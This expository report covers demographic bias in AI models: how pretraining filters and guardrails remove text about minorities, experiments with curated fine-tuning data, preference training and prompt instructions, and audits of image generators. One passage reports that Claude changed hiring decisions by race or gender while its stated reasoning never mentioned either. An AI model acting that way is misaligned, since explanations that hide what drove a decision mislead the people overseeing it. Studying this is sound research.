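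The filtered models predicted text less well than the original model, and the decline was larger for some groups than others. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, but the filtered models did worse on sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. Accuracy also fell more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in White-aligned English. The amount of text removed may partly explain these differences, since a model trained on less text, whatever kind was removed, may do worst on the rarest kinds.

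The strictest filter made the model worse at predicting African American English, but it also made the model's continuations of tweets in that dialect less toxic. On a scale from 0 to 1, toxicity as rated by people fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for African American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for White-aligned English.

The study also found that toxicity scores become unreliable after heavy filtering. Of the strictest model's outputs that Perspective API still rated as probably toxic, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Human raters disagreed with most of the highest scores. A developer who relied on the score would filter the corpus further and remove more harmless text about gay people.

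In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found similar damage from methods used after pretraining. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on harmless comments or steered its output away from toxicity. They measured the damage using perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Crowdworkers found that the detoxified models often changed the subject when continuing tweets written in African American English.

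Xu and colleagues blamed the labelled comments used to train toxicity classifiers. Crowdworkers who don't know a dialect often rate it as toxic. Much real abuse is also aimed at minorities, so a classifier learns to associate the names of those groups with abuse. A pretraining filter that learned from the same labels would have the same fault. Developers could improve the labels by paying people who know the dialect to write them.

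### Quality filters and the people behind web pages

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to identify who had made each site. They ran ten quality and language filters on another page from the same site. When they dropped the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, a filter modelled on GPT-3's removed 33% of pages by home inspectors and 23% of those by estate agents. When they kept only the top 10%, the same filter kept 38% of pages by news correspondents. Pages by people in less prestigious jobs scored slightly lower on all five quality classifiers and scoring models.

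These preferences mostly follow subject matter. A filter trained on Wikipedia and news pages gives high scores to the topics found there and lower scores to pages unlike them, such as a home inspector's website. One language filter was also 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from East Asia as from Northern Europe, although all of the pages had already passed a test for English. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, and others contained names that the filter didn't recognise as English.

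Lucy and colleagues did not measure race or gender, which people rarely state on such pages, and their results contain only a few weak hints about either. A Wikipedia-based classifier removed about 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma" or "mama", twice the average rate, while two language filters favoured pages by people who wrote "mummy". Most filters kept more pages by individuals, although the researchers had expected them to favour companies with professional editors.

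In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) directly measured how filters affect mentions of women and men. They ran seven filters on text from samples of about 103,000 web pages and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed, using the public database Wikidata to identify the people. The C4 word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. But a quality filter trained on pages linked from Reddit removed more mentions of Western men (44.6%) than of Western women (33.1%).

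Before any filtering, women made up 21.5% of the mentions. By the formula above, the word list lowered this to about 21.2% and the quality filter raised it to about 24.7%. The shortage of women therefore came mainly from the web pages themselves (or from Wikidata, which covers more men). Some of the extra text about women that the word list removed was pornography. Among Western women, the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed the occupation "pornographic actor" most often.

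Quality filters are a poor substitute for toxicity filters. The Reddit-based quality filter removed 45% of all sentences but only 31% of those that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful, so the share of flagged sentences was about a quarter larger after filtering. Some developers nonetheless treat selection for quality as enough. For example, *Apertus* (2025) ran a toxicity filter on most of its web text but exempted FineWeb-Edu and a similar corpus as already filtered. Educational pages may well be less toxic than Reddit links, but the older result is a reason to check them for toxicity.

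It is hard to know what the leading companies filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that disclosure had declined. They listed GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 among the models whose reports did not mention filtering for harmful content. The developers of Dolma, the corpus behind OLMo 7B, were an exception and tested their toxicity classifier on several English dialects. The 2026 review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* still describes the loss of minority dialects as an effect of common filtering methods.

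### Filters and guardrails in 2026

The most recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026), tested guardrails as well as filters. Guardrails are models that check a chatbot's prompts and answers while people use it. They can block a user's request, but they don't affect what the chatbot's model learns. The audit ran four filters and three guardrails on sentences from about 103,000 web pages in Common Crawl, the public archive from which developers take most of their web text. It used word lists and Wikidata to identify mentions of gender and region of origin. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system flagged.

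| System | Cisgender / transgender mentions | Mentions of men / women |
|---|---|---|
| C4 word list (filter) | 48.5% / 76.8% | 47.3% / 61.4% |
| Hatebase slur list (filter) | 5.7% / 3.5% | 6.0% / 6.0% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier (filter) | 23.0% / 20.5% | 23.5% / 25.5% |
| HateBERT classifier (filter) | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.1% / 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (guardrail) | 21.5% / 38.1% | 19.4% / 30.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% / 48.1% | 31.3% / 43.3% |
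| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% / 68.3% | 42.1% / 56.5% |

In the audit, four systems flagged transgender mentions 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones. Only one of the four is a pretraining filter, the word list that Dodge and colleagues criticised five years earlier. The Hatebase list flagged cisgender mentions more often because it contains few words about transgender people, and the two classifiers flagged both groups at nearly the same rate. The audit is therefore good evidence against one word list and some guardrails, but much weaker evidence against pretraining filters in general.

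The rates are also hard to interpret because they come from sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about transgender people and 1,000 about cisgender people, and the filters together flag 50 of the first group and 100 of the second. If the C4 list flags 38 of the 50 and 48 of the 100, its rate among flagged sentences is 76% for transgender people and 48% for cisgender people, even though it removes fewer sentences about transgender people. The audit can't rule out this pattern. Its figures also don't quite match its description of the sample. If at least one filter had flagged each sentence, the four filters' rates would add up to at least 100% for each group, but they add up to only 77.3% for cisgender mentions.

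The largest differences were by region. The C4 list flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of them, but only 6.5% of the sentences about Western Europeans. Rates this high may mean that the sample contained many near-identical sentences, such as advertisements from adult sites.

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and said whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the content that filters had flagged and 91.3% of what guardrails had flagged. For example, the Dolma classifier had flagged a sentence explaining how to examine a wart, and a student pointed out that removing it would lose health information. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so the 88.5% figure does not estimate how often filters are wrong across the web.

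Two students are also too few to represent the people whom the text describes. They agreed with each other on 85% of the judgments, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. They wanted to remove some escort advertisements for treating women as commodities, but to keep others because sex workers might otherwise go unrepresented. Better classifiers cannot resolve this conflict, because it is about what a corpus should contain.

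The audit did not cover sexual orientation, so the evidence on gay and lesbian text still comes mainly from C4. The test would be worth repeating on the filters developers use now.

### Whether to keep some toxic text

There is a strong case for filtering as a way to reduce abuse. It made Welbl's models less toxic, and deleting toxic sentences lowered bias scores in the small Cambridge models. A model trained on text with few insults should also have less toxic behaviour to correct later. This matters because post-training tends to suppress such behaviour without erasing it, and further fine-tuning can bring it back, sometimes by accident.

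The main objection to filtering out toxic text is that a model also needs to recognise abuse. A gay user might ask whether a colleague's joke was homophobic, and a model whose training data never included the joke's wording may wrongly reassure him. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that toxicity filtering made models generate less toxic text but also made them worse at identifying it. Fine-tuning reduced these effects but did not eliminate them. Filtering also lowered performance in most areas of question answering, according to a summary in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

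Li and colleagues went further and argued that some toxic text in the training data makes a model easier to correct. They trained versions of Olmo-1B on the same clean text from C4, plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic, including steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text. The table gives toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for ToxiGen, whose toxic prompts target 13 groups, including ethnic and sexual minorities.

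| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan text started out more toxic but ended up less toxic after every correction. The proposed explanation relies on the fact that a model represents concepts as directions in its internal activity. Because it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*, where each *v* is a direction of length 1. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with some harmless concept, moving the model one unit away from toxicity also moves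 it 0.8 units along the harmless concept's direction. In a tiny test model, a concept became less entangled as the model got more data about it. Toxicity was also slightly easier to detect in the internal activity of the Olmo model trained with 4chan text.

But with steering, toxicity began to rise again once 4chan made up more than 10% of the text. Strong steering also damaged the model's general ability to predict text, more so in the 4chan version. The experiment used small models and scored toxicity with Perspective API, which has known errors on text about minorities. It measured abuse, so it can't show whether a chatbot would give gay users worse advice or leave gay people out of its stories.

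The choice of clean text matters even more. C4's word list had already removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people. Li and colleagues therefore compared a corpus that had too little of this writing with one that added 4chan text. A developer could instead add back the ordinary pages. Another option is to keep toxic text but put a note before each passage saying it is toxic, then ask the trained model for non-toxic text. In the same tests, this lowered the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 19.0, but it lowered the score on a second test only from 31.2 to 30.1.

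Filters that judge text by its content can't catch everything. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can pick up traits from another model's output even when the output never mentions them, although *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general the effect is.

### When filtering becomes omission

A filter reduces bias when it removes hostile text about a group and leaves most of the ordinary text. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 documents in the earlier example are hostile and 800 are ordinary. Suppose also that each of three filters removes 10% of the documents about everyone else.

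| Filter | Hostile documents dropped | Ordinary documents dropped | Group's share of the corpus | Hostile share of text about the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1% | 20% |
| Precise | 180 | 40 | 0.87% | 2.6% |
| Blunt | 180 | 320 | 0.56% | 4% |
| Indiscriminate | 100 | 400 | 0.56% | 20% |

The precise filter is worth using, but the indiscriminate one only makes the group appear about half as often, and the group is portrayed just as badly. The C4 word list is closest to the blunt filter for text about gay and lesbian people, because it removed a lot of ordinary writing along with a lot of pornography. It was probably closer to the indiscriminate filter for African American English, since it removed 42% of text in the dialect and a dialect isn't hostile to anyone.

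If a filter removes too much text about a group, a developer can partly compensate by reweighting what remains. Giving the 480 remaining ordinary documents a weight of about 1.8 would return the group to 1% of the corpus. But if the filter removed every page on sexual health for gay men, giving wedding announcements more weight won't teach the model to answer a question about HIV prevention. A better approach is to run a more careful classifier on pages that mention a group before deleting them, which is practical because such pages are a small part of the corpus.

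A developer can't tell from bias scores alone which kind of filter they have, because a model trained on little text about a group may also score close to neutral. The developer also has to ask the model the questions that people in the group ask, and compare its answers with those of a model trained on the unfiltered text.

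## Correcting a trained model with a small curated dataset

Most attempts to reduce bias with curated data fine-tune an existing model rather than change the pretraining corpus, mainly because fine-tuning takes far less compute. Felkner and colleagues used 2,256 GPU-hours to fine-tune 16 small models on two datasets each and test them all. That is little more than 1% of the estimate above for pretraining one model with 7 billion parameters. Outsiders also can't retrain a commercial chatbot from scratch, but they can download an open model and fine-tune it, and OpenAI has let customers fine-tune some of its closed models.

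### Two early successes

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) used only 80 example answers to change how GPT-3 wrote. They chose eight sensitive topics and stated a position on each, for instance that beauty is subjective. They then wrote 80 questions, and a professional writer answered each in 40 to 340 words. Only ten of the questions concerned topics GPT-3 had handled badly. The rest covered subjects such as history, science and why San Francisco doesn't build more housing.

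Raters who did not know which model had written each answer judged that the fine-tuned models matched the chosen positions significantly better on all eight topics. The largest models improved most. Most scores for general ability stayed within 1% of the original. The words the models associated with groups also changed. Before fine-tuning, models of every size favoured insults such as "thug" for Black people. Afterwards they mostly produced neutral or political terms, although new stereotypes appeared, such as "tomboy" for women and "intelligence" for Jewish people.

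Solaiman and Dennison also trained a control, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on 100 snippets from books and Wikipedia. Its toxicity scores fell between those of the original and the corrected model, so part of the improvement came from training on any well-written prose. The control was a loose match because the test prompts were questions and the snippets were not in question-and-answer form. Training it on the 70 answers on general subjects would have made it a closer match. The raters measured agreement with positions that two OpenAI researchers had picked, which is not the same as fairness to users.

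Felkner's group used far more text: 118,894 American news articles on LGBTQ issues and 4.3 million tweets. They found the tweets through hashtags for LGBTQ events and for campaigns against anti-transgender bills. Fine-tuning on the news lowered the average WinoQueer score from 66.5% to 57.2%, and fine-tuning on the tweets lowered it to 49.5%, half a percentage point below the ideal of 50%.

That average overstates how well the tweets worked, because half of the models trained on them ended below 50%, with GPT-2 XL at 36.7%, and offset those above it. The average distance from 50% fell from 16.5 points to 7.5. The news articles made BLOOM-560m considerably worse, raising its score from 65.1% to 73.9%. Felkner and colleagues concluded that text by the community works better than text about it, but tweets are also shorter than news articles and closer in style to the test sentences, which may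 explain some of the difference. No model in the study was further trained on unrelated news or tweets, so it is unknown how much of the fall any further training would have produced.

### A corrected dataset in four steps

Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, ran the missing control. They first built a program to correct a dataset, and applied it to Small Heap, 50 million tokens of web pages, news and Wikipedia. The program works in four steps:

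1. **Word lists.** GPT-4.1 proposes words that name a group, and a person deletes the unsuitable ones, such as "manager" for men. For gender, 142 pairs remained.
2. **Counting.** The program counts each group's words and calculates the distance from an equal split. Small Heap had 592,243 male words and 235,461 female ones, a distance of 0.22.
3. **Filtering.** One language model flags possible stereotypes. A larger one looks for features such as a generalisation about a whole group, and a formula turns these into a score. The program deletes the highest-scoring sentences, 13,452 of them for gender.
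4. **Swapping.** In some of the remaining sentences, the program replaces words for the larger group with words for the smaller one.

The team tried two kinds of swap. The basic swap gives each eligible sentence a 50% chance of being changed. The careful swap skips sentences with political or historical words, changes only as many as balance requires, and uses a language model to choose most of the replacements and check the results. The careful swap changed 80,279 sentences and cut the imbalance from 0.22 to 0.08, a 58% to 42% split. The basic swap changed 189,667 sentences but cut the imbalance only to 0.12, presumably because it overshot and left more female words than male ones. A person who checked 100 sentences found that the careful swap had made the right decision in 77% and the basic swap in 40%.

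The careful swap barely worked for religion, where the imbalance fell only from 0.41 to 0.38. Writers use "he" and "she" constantly, but they seldom mention someone's religion unless it matters to the sentence. For example, the program changed a Catholic school to a Hindu one in a text about students protesting because the school had reportedly fired a teacher who named her female partner in an obituary. Race and sexual orientation, which the study did not cover, would probably be as difficult as religion. The stereotype filter also made mistakes, such as giving a high score to the plain statement that a man was a Muslim Somali immigrant.

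### What the control revealed

Görge and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B on the text they had corrected for gender. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. As a control, they fine-tuned each model the same way on a similar amount of unedited Small Heap text, using only sentences with gendered words.

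The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. HellaSwag tests general ability by having the model choose the most sensible continuation of a scene. RedditBias compares how well a model predicts sentences about a group with how well it predicts matching sentences about the majority, and HONEST measures how often completions contain hurtful words. The last two rows show the female share of gendered completions in the team's own test, in which a model completes openings such as "The nurse is a" and "The engineer is a".

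| Test | Original model | Unedited text | Basic swap | Careful swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (higher is better) | 60.0% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| RedditBias (ideal 0) | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.41 | −1.55 |
| HONEST (lower is better) | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50%) | 64.1% | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.5% |
| BBQ, gender (ideal 0) | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Female share, stereotypically female jobs | 71% | 60% | 85% | 74% |
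| Female share, stereotypically male jobs | 21% | 20% | 64% | 47% |

The careful swap scored better than the original model on all four standard bias tests, but fine-tuning on unedited text did better still on three of them. On BBQ, the score fell by 0.035 with the careful swap and by 0.097 with unedited text, so the corrections themselves raised it by 0.062. A comparison with the original model alone would not have shown that increase. Across the three models and four tests, unedited text beat the careful swap in 8 of 12 comparisons.

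Fine-tuning also damaged the model. Its HellaSwag score fell by 6.4 points with the unedited text and by 5.4 with the careful swap, so the corrections did not cause the drop. This loss may explain some of the improvement in bias scores, since a model that predicts text less well can score closer to chance. RedditBias is especially susceptible because it divides the average difference between sentences by their variability, so noisier predictions bring the result closer to zero.

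The corrections had a clear effect only on the completions about jobs. In stereotypically male jobs, the female share rose from 20% with the unedited text to 47% with the careful swap. In stereotypically female jobs it also rose, from 60% to 74%, which Görge and colleagues rightly call overcorrection. But the gap between the two kinds of job narrowed from 40 points to 27, and it narrowed in the smaller models too, so the careful swap weakened the stereotype as well as adding women. This is the study's best evidence for curated data, though it comes from sentence completions rather than conversations with a chatbot.

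Any test of a corrected dataset needs at least three versions of the model: the original, one fine-tuned on the uncorrected text and one fine-tuned on the corrected text. The two datasets should match in length and subject, and both fine-tuned models should get the same amount of training. If the curated text is new, as with Solaiman and Dennison's answers, no uncorrected version exists, and the best control is text in the same form on neutral subjects. Researchers should also repeat each run to get margins of error, which Görge and colleagues don't give, though some of their gaps are small.

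### Why the corrections did not do more

Görge and colleagues suggest that their dataset, at 18.7 million tokens, may have been too small to override what large models learned from vastly more text. Their results give this some support, because the largest model changed least. Compared with the unedited text, the female share in stereotypically male jobs rose by 35 points in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 32 points in the 1-billion model and 28 points in the 8-billion model. But 28 points is a large change, and far smaller datasets have changed models at least as big. Solaiman and Dennison used 80 answers to change a 175-billion-parameter model, and Sun's group used 431 to reverse Llama 3's word pairings. The content of the examples seems to matter at least as much as their number.

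Another suggestion is that a model keeps the associations it has already learned because deleting stereotypes from the new text doesn't counter those in the old text. This is plausible and fits Yahia and colleagues' finding that associations form early in pretraining and persist. But Görge's group never trained a model on filtered text without swaps, so they can't show how little the filtering did. The suggestion also doesn't explain why training on unedited text, stereotypes included, improved all four of Llama 8B's standard bias scores.

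The direction of the swaps explains the overcorrection much better, because the program only turned men into women. Suppose eight of ten nurses and two of ten engineers in a text are women, and the program changes half of the men. The text now has nine female nurses and six female engineers, which is close to the basic swap's results in the table. The team swapped in one direction because keeping both versions of each sentence would have doubled the dataset. They could have avoided both the overcorrection and the larger dataset with Hall Maudslay and colleagues' method, which swaps in both directions in a random half of the documents.

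The job completions support the last suggestion, that the standard tests are too coarse. Averaged over all 20 jobs, the female share would be 40% with the unedited text and 61% with the careful swap, so the model would appear to have moved slightly further from an even split. The weakening of the stereotype is visible only in the figures for individual jobs. However, the team designed this test itself, and it measures something very close to what the swaps changed. Developers should have to name a better test before training starts if they want to blame a disappointing result on coarse tests.

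### Training on preferences

Developers can also leave the text as it is and change the model's behaviour in other ways. Preference training is the closest to data curation, because someone still has to choose which answers to reward. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, used a common form of it called direct preference optimization on Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each pair of answers, the training penalty is

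−log σ(β[log(*p*₁/*q*₁) − log(*p*₂/*q*₂)])

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the model's current probabilities for the better and the worse answer, *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the probabilities before training, σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. At the start, the penalty is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, it falls to 0.63.

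The pairs came from 3,847 BBQ questions about men and women. The researchers also tested the models on BBQ's other categories. For questions that contain the answer, average accuracy rose by 26 points in Mistral, 11 in Llama and 5 in Qwen. For questions that lack the answer, it rose by about 3 or 4 points, but all three models got worse at questions about physical appearance, and Llama also got worse at those about sexual orientation and disability.

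Paraschou and colleagues attribute the losses to "bias spillover", in which correcting one bias worsens another. The cause may be simpler. In half of the training pairs the better answer names a person, so the models may have become more likely to name someone when they should have answered "unknown". The study had no control trained on unrelated multiple-choice questions, which would help to decide between these explanations. Part of Mistral's gain also came from following the answer format, because it had often failed to reply with a single letter as asked. Whatever caused the losses, developers who correct gender bias should check for bias against other groups afterwards. Companies can achieve more by training on judged answers, as OpenAI found when reinforcement learning removed most of its models' gender stereotyping.

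### Telling a model to be fair

Instructions are the easiest remedy to apply and among the least reliable. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four warnings against discrimination in hiring, and the warnings stopped working once the prompts described a real company. With Meta's name, location and culture added, the gap in interview rates reached 11 points in one open model and 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, always in favour of Black candidates over white ones. Deleting Meta's phrases about diversity made little difference. The models' explanations didn't reveal the bias either. Claude changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or gender changed, but never mentioned either in its reasoning.

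An instruction can also move a model's decisions further from those it would make without knowing a person's race or gender. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models 65 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without this information. They measured how far the information shifted the log odds of "yes". A shift of 1.34 would change a 50% chance of approval to 79% or 21%, depending on its direction.

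| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B: average shift | GPT-4.1: average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| An instruction to answer as if it did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions reduced the average favouritism towards particular groups, though not to zero. They also changed individual decisions a great deal, partly by making "yes" more likely in general. In one scholarship case, GPT-4.1 went from favouring men to disfavouring them. An audit of group averages alone would miss most of these changes.

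### Hiding or erasing the group

Christian and Mazor's remedy, self-blinding, lets a model remove race and gender from a question and send it to a fresh copy of itself. When the researchers wrote the redacted question and supplied the copy's answer, Qwen and GPT-4.1 mostly followed it, and neither showed significant bias for or against any group. The models did less well on their own. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen consulted a copy in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. When told not to discriminate, they almost never consulted one. Qwen also left gendered pronouns in most of its redacted questions. A company could have a separate program do the redaction, but answers would be slower and more expensive.

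Blinding suits decisions in which the user's group is irrelevant, but it can do harm when the group matters. If Daniel asks for help with his wedding speech and mentions his husband, a copy of the model that receives only "my partner" may write about a bride. If a woman asks about her dose of zolpidem, the model needs her sex to answer properly. Redaction is also much harder when a user's dialect reveals their group, since the program would have to rewrite the whole message.

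Karvonen and Marks tried to erase the information inside the model instead. They ran a set of synthetic prompts about people of different races and genders through each model and recorded its internal activity. The difference between the average activity for two groups gives a direction, *u*, which they scaled to length 1. At every layer and every token, they then replaced the activity *v* with

*v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

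where *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. If men average 4 along the gender direction and women average −2, the midpoint is 1, and the formula moves every candidate to 1 while leaving the rest of the activity as it was.

In four open models, this reduced the gaps in interview rates to under 2.5 points in every test and usually to under 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was an alumni group at Howard University or Morehouse College, two historically Black institutions, which removing names from a résumé would not hide. The method lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. It requires access to a model's internal activity. Karvonen and Marks tested it only on yes-or-no decisions, and only for Black and white candidates and for men and women.

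For such decisions, both methods are supported by better evidence than any fine-tuning dataset described here, but they help little with open-ended writing. A request for a bedtime story about a family contains no mention of a group to hide, and moving a model to the midpoint between men and women would not put two mothers in the story. Changing what a model writes by default requires an instruction, a reward or different examples, so curated data is most useful for this kind of task.

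### What developers disclose

Companies could report this kind of evidence in their system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes their results on bias and integrity as similar to those of earlier models, with very low rates of refusing harmless requests. Another 2026 Anthropic card divides the subject into political even-handedness, election integrity and BBQ, a multiple-choice test that is the only one of the three about demographic groups. BBQ can't show whether a chatbot blames men more than women, gives worse advice to people who write in dialect or leaves gay couples out of its stories.

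AI companies give political bias more prominence. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) calls political even-handedness the lens through which the company trains Claude and evaluates it for bias. OpenAI has also published a bias report on its GPT-5 models, which according to Fox News measured political bias. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists the model's hacking ability first among the things to know about its safety. Some of the emphasis on political bias may reflect demand, since American federal buyers ask for political neutrality.

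It is also impossible to infer anything about the training data from a BBQ score, because a good score could come from curated examples, rewards or a habit of answering "unknown". Raman, Shen and colleagues argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) that nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for a model with so many uses, but that the companies that build and deploy it can be held to a fair process. For curated data, that process could include publishing results for each group from the original model, a model trained on the uncorrected data and a model trained on the corrected data. Developers wouldn't have to release the data itself.

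## Image generators and their training pictures

A chatbot can write about a nurse without mentioning the nurse's gender or race, but an image generator given only the prompt "a nurse" usually has to supply an apparent gender and a skin colour. A realistic face has some skin colour, and most viewers will take it for a man's or a woman's. Image generators therefore mostly can't leave the group unstated, which is one of the four targets for a fair output, unless they show people from behind.

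### Labels for people who don't exist

Anyone who wants to balance training pictures, or count who appears in generated ones, first has to label the people in them. Many audits use DeepFace, a program that assigns each face to one of two genders and one of six racial groups. A generated person has no real gender or race, so the label records only how the program classifies the face. The two gender options leave out non-binary people, and the program relies on cues such as hair and make-up, which are partly the stereotypes under study. Adding a third option wouldn't help much, because inferring from someone's looks that they are non-binary risks misrepresenting them (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023, *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*).

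Racial categories vary from country to country, and programs make more mistakes with some groups than others. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs almost never got the gender of lighter-skinned men wrong but misclassified over 30% of darker-skinned women. Some researchers therefore measure skin tone instead of race. The widely used Fitzpatrick scale, however, describes how skin reacts to the sun, and its creator developed it mainly for white people. The newer Monk scale has ten tones and covers dark skin better, but *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) notes that lighting can shift a measurement by more than one tone. In that audit, the blush on generated women's cheeks also made their skin register as darker.

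Sexual orientation can't be read from a face. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published a study in which a program was given dating-site photographs of one gay man and one straight man, and identified the gay man 81% of the time. Critics replied that the program was probably using grooming, glasses and camera angles, which people choose for a dating profile. An auditor can instead count same-sex couples in generated images, or look at what a model draws when the prompt mentions orientation. Nover's *AI struggles with gender and race* cites a *Wired* report that image generators routinely gave LGBTQ people purple hair. None of the audits below counted couples, although it would be easy to request 1,000 pictures of a couple on their wedding day and count how many show two men or two women.

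### From the first audits to current models

Two audits from 2023 set the pattern for later ones. Stanford HAI's *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) summarises the first, in which Federico Bianchi, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion, a popular open model, and OpenAI's DALL-E. Both produced stereotyped images from ordinary prompts about traits, jobs and objects. In the second, Sasha Luccioni and colleagues examined generated pictures of about 150 occupations and found that they mostly showed men and white people.

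Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested whether later versions of Stable Diffusion were fairer. They generated 8,000 pictures from four versions, using 20 occupations and five gender-neutral phrasings such as "a headshot of a programmer". DeepFace labelled 76.4% of the people as men. The table gives the share of women in pictures of five of the jobs, and includes a test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1 that used only 20 pictures per job.

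| Occupation | US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | GPT-image-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 22% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| Construction worker | 4% | 1% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Firefighter | 8% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| Cleaner | 46% | 14% | 9% | 8% | 35% |
| Nurse | 87% | 65% | 60% | 58% | 65% |

Stable Diffusion drew too few women even in jobs that women dominate. Across ten such jobs, 57.6% of the people it drew were men. Newer versions did not steadily improve, as men's overall share rose from 77% in version 1.5 to 81% in XL, then fell to 70% in 3 Medium. Even so, 98% of the pilots drawn by 3 Medium were men, compared with 80–88% in the earlier versions. One of the researchers checked 50 of DeepFace's labels and agreed with 48, so labeling errors are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

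Commercial generators also show mostly men in technical jobs. In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4 with 25 prompts based on university lectures, such as a request for a software engineer debugging a project. They made ten pictures per prompt with each model, and two people labelled them. Of GPT Image 2's 134 pictures of one person, 9 showed a woman, all in pictures about user interfaces. Of Imagen 4's 114, 18 showed a woman, ten of them in pictures about using AI. The person had light skin in about 84% of GPT Image 2's single-person pictures and 95% of Imagen 4's.

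Entezami and colleagues conclude that both models draw groups with more balance than individuals, but their counts support this much better for GPT Image 2. Women were 46% of the people in its group pictures, which is close to half. They were only 20% in Imagen 4's, where another 16% had no clear gender, and this is closer to the actual share of women among American computer science undergraduates, about 24%. GPT Image 2 may balance groups better than individuals because developers look for variety within a picture, which a picture of one person can't show.

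Prompts that don't mention a job show a model's defaults more directly. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* tested "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic", and ran each prompt 400 times on each of two models. Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew women 93.7% of the time, while GPT Image 1.5 drew men 70.6% of the time. GPT Image 1.5's results depended heavily on the wording, with 99.2% men for "a human being" and 27.5% for "someone". DeepFace labelled about 96% of the people from both models as white, and none of Gemini's 1,600 as Black.

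An overall average can also hide differences between senior and junior jobs. Sadeghiani (2025), in *Generative AI Carries Non-Democratic Biases and Stereotypes*, made 444 pictures of 37 occupations with Microsoft Designer, Meta AI and Ideogram. Women were 42% of the people overall, but 16% of those in ten senior roles and 57% of those in ten junior ones. Black people were 5% of those in the senior roles and 8% of those in the junior ones. Each occupation had only 12 pictures, so the figures for single occupations are very rough.

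### Prompts that users don't see

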